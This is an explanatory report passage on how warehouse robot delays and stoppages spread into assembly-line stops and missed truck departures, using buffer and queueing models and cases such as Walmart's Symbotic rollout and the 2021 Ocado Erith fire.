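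Research on how disruptions spread has mostly looked at whole supply chains. *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025), an MIT report based on more than 40 experts and over 200 articles, points out that supply-chain risk studies usually treat a warehouse as a single node in a larger network. The steps between a robot and a customer are easier to see in worked examples. The numbers in these examples are invented unless a source is named.

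### A late parts cart

Suppose an assembly line finishes one product a minute and fits one bracket to each. Two bins of 40 brackets stand beside the line. When a worker empties the first bin, the software sends a robot for a full one, and the second bin keeps the line going for another 40 minutes. The trip normally takes 15 minutes, which leaves 25 to spare. This stock is a buffer, and the line stops only for the part of a delay that exceeds it:

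line stop = max(0, delay − spare time).

A delay of 24 minutes therefore has no effect, while a delay of 30 minutes stops the line for 5 minutes, and the plant makes five fewer products. Every station stops, including those with plenty of parts. If the plant's customer also works just-in-time, the customer's buffer then starts to shrink. Supply-chain researchers call this kind of spread the ripple effect.

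A localisation error can delay the cart in two ways. If staff have moved the pallets near the bracket store, the robot may lose its position and wait for help. It may also stop one rack bay away from the right place, pick up a bin of longer brackets and deliver it on time. If nobody checks the bin on arrival, staff will notice the mistake only when the old bin runs out, and the line will then stop for at least the 15 minutes another trip takes.

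Some plants deliver parts, such as car seats in different colours, in the order of the products on the line. This is called just-in-sequence supply. Spare seats give little protection against delays, because the next car needs a particular seat.

The frequency of line stops depends heavily on how long robots stay stuck. Suppose robots make 100 deliveries an hour to lines like this one, and that 3 missions in 200 end in a stop that also holds up 10 other robots, as in the earlier traffic example after a layout change. About 16.5% of deliveries are then caught in a stop. If the lengths of the stops follow an exponential distribution, a common simple model for repair times, the share that outlast the spare time is

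P(stop longer than s) = e^(−s/m),

where s is the spare time and m is the average length of a stop. With m at 5 minutes and s at 25, the share is 0.7%, and some line stops about once every nine hours. If staff take longer to reach the robots and m rises to 10 minutes, a line stops about every 44 minutes. A third bin at each station adds 40 minutes of spare time and reduces this to once in 40 hours. The model is crude, because it assumes that every robot in the queue waits for the full length of the stop, but it explains why a plant can run smoothly for months and then get into trouble after a fairly small change.

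### A late tote and a truck's departure

Delivery warehouses work to fixed deadlines. Suppose a truck leaves at 20:00, loading takes the last 20 minutes, and packing and labelling take the 25 minutes before that. A tote (the plastic box that holds the goods for an order) must reach the packing station by 19:15. If a robot normally brings it at 19:05, there are 10 minutes to spare.

If a tote is due 10 minutes before its truck leaves, a 9-minute delay doesn't affect the delivery, but an 11-minute delay means the tote misses the truck. If the next truck to that town leaves the following evening, the customer waits an extra day. An assembly line, by contrast, loses only the minutes by which a delay exceeds its buffer.

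Orders for several items are more likely to be delayed, because the packer has to wait for the slowest tote. If each tote has a 99% chance of arriving in time and delays are independent, an order that needs five totes has about a 95% chance of having them all in time. A dispatcher can hold the truck for a missing tote, but then every other parcel on board leaves late too.

Retailers also set an order cut-off, the latest time at which a customer can order and still get the promised delivery date. An earlier cut-off gives the robots more time but loses some sales, and competition pushes retailers towards later ones. The head of public relations at AutoStore, which makes storage robots, told the Los Angeles Times that customers now want goods within the hour rather than within the week (*How an army of rolling robots acts as Santa's little helpers*, 2026).

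Walmart wants trucks to reach its shops at predictable intervals, with pallets packed in the order staff fill the shelves, so that managers can schedule those staff more exactly. Mint's *For Walmart, replacing humans with robots is a multibillion-dollar struggle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, describes the plan. If the plan works, a late truck will also leave shop workers waiting.

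### Why uneven arrivals hurt more in a busy building

Robots that arrive in bunches cause longer queues than the same number arriving evenly. For example, a pallet-wrapping machine by the loading dock might take 2 minutes per pallet. When a robot stops in an aisle, the machine runs out of work, and then several pallets arrive together. The machine can make up for the idle minutes only if it has spare capacity later.

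Kingman's approximation, which the British mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, estimates the average wait at a single machine:

W ≈ (u / (1 − u)) × ((cₐ² + cₛ²) / 2) × τ

- W is the average time a pallet waits before the machine starts on it.
- τ is the average time the machine needs for one pallet.
- u is utilisation, the share of time the machine is busy. It equals the average number of arrivals per minute multiplied by τ in minutes.
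- cₐ measures how uneven the arrivals are. It is the standard deviation of the times between arrivals divided by their mean, so it is 0 for perfectly regular arrivals and 1 for the standard model of random ones.
- cₛ is the same measure for the time the machine takes.

If cₐ and cₛ are both 1, the formula becomes the one used earlier for waits at a crowded crossing. The table sets τ to 2 minutes and cₛ to 0.5, and compares fairly even arrivals (cₐ = 0.5) with bunched ones (cₐ = 1.5).

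| Utilisation | Wait, even arrivals (min) | Wait, bunched arrivals (min) | Added wait (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.75 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 22.5 | 18 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 47.5 | 38 |

Bunching makes the wait five times as long at every level of utilisation. At 60% utilisation, this adds only 3 minutes, so a pallet with 10 minutes to spare would usually still reach its truck in time. At 90%, it adds 18 minutes, and many pallets would arrive too late.

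The formula is most accurate when the machine is busy, and it gives an average over a long, steady period. It also treats the times between arrivals as independent. Robots released together from a jam do not arrive independently, so real queues after a stoppage can be longer than the calculated average.

Ordinary unevenness delays a fleet of interchangeable robots much less than a single machine, because any free robot can take the next job. Suppose the illustrative fleet of 100 robots must complete 1,200 missions an hour. Its capacity is 1,404 missions an hour with one stop in every 200 missions, and 1,244 with three stops. With cₐ and cₛ both at 1, a common extension of Kingman's formula to many servers gives an average wait for a free robot of about 2 seconds at the lower stop rate and 50 seconds at the higher one. Lifts, wrapping machines and dock doors are more vulnerable to uneven arrivals,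 because goods often have no other way through.

### Recovering from a half-hour stoppage

Pooling robots doesn't help when all of them stop at once, for example because new racking has left the whole fleet unable to match its scans to the map. If the fleet stands still for half an hour while orders continue to arrive at 1,200 an hour, 600 missions pile up. After the restart, only the capacity above current demand can reduce the pile:

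recovery time = backlog / (capacity − demand).

| Capacity (missions per hour) | Spare capacity | Time to clear 600 missions | Missions delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (no stops) | 300 | 2 hours | 3,000 |
| 1,404 | 204 | about 3 hours | about 4,100 |
| 1,244 | 44 | about 14 hours | about 17,000 |

Capacity in the last row is only 11% lower than in the row above, but recovery takes more than four times as long. If the fleet handles jobs in the order they arrive, the first delayed mission waits 30 minutes and later ones wait steadily less. The average delay is 15 minutes in all three cases, so a manager who looked only at that average would miss the difference in recovery time.

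If the stoppage begins at 10:00, the backlog is gone before 13:30 with a capacity of 1,404. With a capacity of 1,244, a tote requested at 19:00 still arrives about 11 minutes late and misses the 20:00 truck because of a stoppage that ended more than eight hours earlier. The incident record for that tote would probably show only that no robot was free.

Customers request 19,200 missions in a 16-hour day. At 1,244 missions an hour, the fleet can complete up to 19,282 with one half-hour stoppage, barely enough to meet demand. With two stoppages a day, it can complete only 18,660, and the backlog grows by 540 missions every day until demand falls or somebody fixes the cause.

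Fleet software can protect urgent totes by moving them to the front of the queue. This works well while the backlog includes enough jobs that can wait, such as restocking for the next morning. In the last hour before a departure, when most jobs are for the same few trucks, reordering them helps much less.

### What stops the spread

Adding a little capacity makes a large difference when a fleet has almost none to spare. The following table shows the effect of adding one measure at a time to the fleet with a capacity of 1,244.

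| Measure | Spare capacity (missions per hour) | Time to clear 600 missions | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 13.6 hours | Late orders |
| 10 more robots | 168 | 3.6 hours | Purchase, charging space, more crowded aisles |
| 8 workers moving 10 loads an hour each | 124 | 4.8 hours | Wages, training, keeping staff available |
| 10% of work sent to another site | 164 | 3.7 hours | Longer journeys, spare capacity elsewhere |

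The figure for extra robots holds only if they add no congestion. On a cramped floor, a larger fleet might finish fewer tasks, as it did in simulations by Zheng and colleagues. If an outdated map caused the extra stops, correcting it would restore the capacity of 1,404 and should cost less than buying robots.

Switching to manual work also requires preparation. MIT's Warehouse of the Future Initiative's *Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of The Future* recommends that companies keep a manual fallback for complete system failures, and warns that high staff turnover erodes knowledge of the operation. If staff have not moved goods by hand for three years, there may be nobody who remembers the procedure. Manual work is also physically difficult in some buildings. A retail executive told Rodríguez García and colleagues that most high-density storage systems have to stop completely when something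 fails.

The initiative also recommends backups, including three copies of the warehouse management system. These protect against a crashed server or a lost connection, but not against distribution shift, because a backup of an outdated map has the same errors in its rack layout.

Rerouting orders to another site works only if that site has the goods and the capacity and is not affected by the same fault. It is a good remedy when racking has been moved in one building, but would work poorly after a faulty software update, which Rodríguez García and colleagues warn could disrupt several sites that use the same robots.

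Spare stock delays the effect of a stoppage but, unlike the other measures, does not reduce the backlog. The third bin of brackets gives staff 40 more minutes to solve the problem, but once the line has used it, the robots have an extra bin to replace. A distribution shift across the whole site also drains the spare stock of every part at the same time, so the refill orders arrive together when capacity is lowest.

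### Lean stock or more slack

Stock ties up money and floor space, and goods in storage can spoil or go out of fashion. Supporters of lean production also argue that large buffers hide problems. A line with three hours of parts beside it would keep running while its robots got slower every week, and managers might not investigate a gradual shift until it became serious. With 25 minutes of spare time, they would find out much sooner.

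Automation can also justify holding less stock. Dave Guggina, then head of Walmart's supply chain, said in NECN's *Walmart is opening five automated distribution centers* that automated buildings give the company more accurate, nearly real-time data on what it owns and where. Walmart can therefore predict demand better and spend less on safety stock, the extra goods kept to prevent a product from running out.

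Safety stock covers both errors in inventory records and delays in moving goods. More accurate records let a company hold less stock against errors, but they don't prevent delays, such as when one robot is stuck behind another in an aisle. If automation also makes long stoppages more likely, a company that cuts its stock because its records have improved may cut too much.

Idle machines are also expensive, which is the main argument against keeping spare robots. According to Mint, the grocer Kroger announced a $2.6 billion charge to close three automated centres after its automated network missed its financial targets. But a manager who raises utilisation from 60% to 90% to recover the investment in automation also makes every delay harder to absorb.

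Buffers make the most sense for small, cheap parts. Suppose a bin of 40 brackets costs $200 and holding stock costs 20% of its value a year, so an extra bin costs $40 a year to hold. If a stopped line loses $1,000 a minute, preventing one five-minute stop would save $5,000, enough to hold the bin for 125 years. A bin of 40 electronic control units at $500 each would cost $4,000 a year to hold, and would pay for itself only if it prevented nearly one such stop every year. Floor space beside the line may limit the use of buffers before cost does.

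For expensive or bulky goods, spare transport capacity is usually better than buffer stock, because a spare robot can carry whichever part is late. Buffers can still hide problems, as lean production warns, but a site can detect slowing deliveries without stopping a line if it records how late each robot arrives, even when a buffer prevents any harm.

### Walmart's automated warehouses

No public case appears to trace a shift in perception or localisation all the way to a missed delivery or a stopped line. Several recorded disruptions include part of that chain, most recently Walmart's. Symbotic is installing systems in which small robots carry goods between unloading areas and storage racks while robot arms build pallets for the shops. About 80% of Walmart's automation construction projects are conversions of existing buildings that stay in service during the work, so conditions can change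 while goods are still moving.

People familiar with the work told the Wall Street Journal that even a build-up of dust can stop the robots, and that stoppages can lead to a chain of other problems. The newspaper did not explain how the dust stops them. It might collect on a sensor's lens, which could be a gradual distribution shift, or clog moving parts such as bearings, which would be an ordinary maintenance fault.

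A Symbotic spokesman said just under 10% of robots were under repair last year and about 5% in recent months. In the illustrative fleet, removing 10% of the robots would reduce capacity from 1,404 to about 1,264, and clearing 600 missions would take over nine hours. Removing 5% would leave capacity at about 1,334, and recovery would take four and a half hours. A small gain in capacity could therefore roughly halve the recovery time. Symbotic's figures do not separate breakdowns from routine maintenance or show how many deliveries were late.

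AutoStore's robots have 99.7% uptime at a warehouse in Torrance, California, the Los Angeles Times reports. This figure measures time in operation, so it is not directly comparable with a count of robots in repair. If it describes the whole system, it would allow one half-hour stoppage every week, since half an hour is about 0.3% of a week.

The cardboard boxes that Walmart had used for more than two decades were too big for the new systems. It is replacing them with boxes 1½ inches shorter, which workers have to tape closed. This mismatch is not a distribution shift in the usual sense, because the boxes had not changed and the limit seems to be mechanical. Walmart is adapting its boxes to the machines, much as Amazon adapts its floors with printed markers.

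The closest case to a failure with unfamiliar goods involved a seasonal product, frozen turkeys. El Diario NY's *Automatización de Walmart eleva hasta $550,000 al mes el gasto eléctrico* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the same report, describes an automated grocery warehouse in California where robot arms mishandled large frozen turkeys before Thanksgiving. Walmart had to supply the shops from nearby sites, which limited the damage.

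Even so, the cause may not have been distribution shift. The arms may have misjudged the turkeys' shape, or the birds may have been too heavy or slippery for the grippers. The fault was also in handling goods, not navigation, and the account does not mention any shop that ran out of turkeys.

Walmart evidently considers such problems manageable. CNA's *Walmart commits $6 billion to expand Symbotic deal* reports that on 29 October 2026, after the Journal's article, Walmart extended its agreement with Symbotic to bring more automation to 25 regional distribution centres.

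### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

A small accident can disrupt deliveries for months. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of a warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), nobody was injured and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid.

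The Grocer reported that the company cancelled thousands of orders or diverted them to other sites. Erith was working again as a delivery base within three days and fulfilling orders itself within a week, though at reduced capacity. Management expected full capacity only by the end of November, more than four months after the fire, according to a transcript published by Alpha Spread.

In its trading statement, Ocado Group estimated the loss at around 300,000 orders, or £35 million of revenue, even after allowing for extra capacity at other warehouses. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* put Erith's normal output at up to 150,000 orders a week, so the loss equalled at least two weeks of output. London South East reported a further operating loss of about £10 million and write-offs of another £10 million.

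Rodríguez García and colleagues write that the fire led to the cancellation of about 300,000 orders, but this overstates how many customers did not receive their groceries. On the call with investors, management described the cancelled orders as a small number. The rest were mainly orders that Ocado had expected to take as it grew but could not accept without the capacity. Most of the harm was therefore a shortage of delivery slots, which records of late deliveries do not include.

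Ocado's public statements do not explain why the robots collided. The cause could have been a localisation error, a mechanical fault, a lost radio message or a mistake in the traffic software. An adviser at an integration company told Rodríguez García and colleagues that robots in such systems pass within millimetres of one another, so a slight movement might cause a collision. According to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reports sales growth as it expands its infrastructure*, Ocado later upgraded to a new series of robots intended to prevent fires from the same cause. The upgrade does not show what caused the collision, so the case cannot be counted as distribution shift.

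An earlier fire, at Ocado's Andover warehouse in 2019, started when an electrical fault in a battery-charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid. The fault had nothing to do with unfamiliar conditions. The fire burned for four days, and rebuilding took two years and cost £100 million.

### What the MIT interviews add

The strongest support for localisation as a practical problem comes from Rodríguez García and colleagues' interview with a former engineer at a maker of autonomous mobile robots. The engineer said the robots' biggest weakness is mislocalisation or poor navigation, which sends them to the wrong place or causes collisions. According to the report, wet floors and extreme temperatures also affect their performance. The engineer's account is expert opinion based on direct experience, but the report does not count localisation or navigation failures or trace any to a late order.

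The report's list of 26 weaknesses does not include distribution shift. It would fall partly under sensor problems and partly under "automation rigidity", the report's term for a system's inability to switch to another way of working. The report's clearest example of a costly software failure is a fault in the warehouse management system of ASOS, an online fashion retailer. The fault reduced the stock that customers could buy and led to an estimated $25 million in lost sales. The report describes it as a software glitch, which could happen without any robot misreading its surroundings.

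*Managing technology-related disruptions and vulnerabilities in highly automated warehouse systems* (Rodríguez-García, Kembro and colleagues, 2025), a later journal review by some of the same researchers, counts 48 weaknesses. Its clearest warning about cascades concerns cyberattacks, which can spread through closely connected systems. The review also finds that research covers some methods of managing such risks more than others.

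Public evidence may be thin partly because the robot's manufacturer, the warehouse and the haulier each hold part of the record. Showing that a moved rack led to a missed departure would require matching all three parts by time. Buffers also hide some failures, since a 20-minute delay from a localisation failure has no visible effect on a production line with 25 minutes to spare.

### What downtime costs, according to vendors

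Most published figures for the cost of warehouse downtime come from companies that sell a remedy. Synergy Logistics, for example, sells warehouse management software and promotes a version that can keep running on site when the internet connection fails. Its survey found that 84% of organisations had at least one significant disruption in 24 months. Two accounts of this research differ on the top of the cost range. FreightWaves' *Warehouses face $100K-hour downtime risk as cloud outages mount* gives a range of $5,000 to $100,000 an hour, while a Synergy Logistics press release (2026) reports that a significant portion of respondents put the cost above $100,000.

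At $5,000 to $100,000 an hour, the illustrative fleet's half-hour stoppage would cost $2,500 to $50,000. That range is too wide to help a manager decide how many spare robots to buy. It also leaves out the time the fleet needs to catch up, unless respondents counted that time as downtime. A site would do better to count its own missed trucks and line stops.

Synergy's chief operating officer, Brian Kirst, also told FreightWaves that partial outages often do more damage than complete ones because they create doubt throughout the operation. This fits the backlog example, in which a fleet running slightly too slowly causes far more late missions than the half-hour stoppage alone would have. However, Kirst was talking about cloud connections, and his company sells protection against such outages.

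Lucas Systems, which sells technology for distribution centres, surveyed 114 supply-chain executives in the United States. MH&L News reports that 77% described at least half of their hardware or software systems as too rigid to respond to unplanned disruptions. About 60% of that group, or roughly 53 people, estimated that this had added 11% to 25% to their operating costs or losses. The disruptions included equipment failures, labour shortages and sudden peaks in demand, so the added cost cannot be attributed to robots, let alone to distribution shift.
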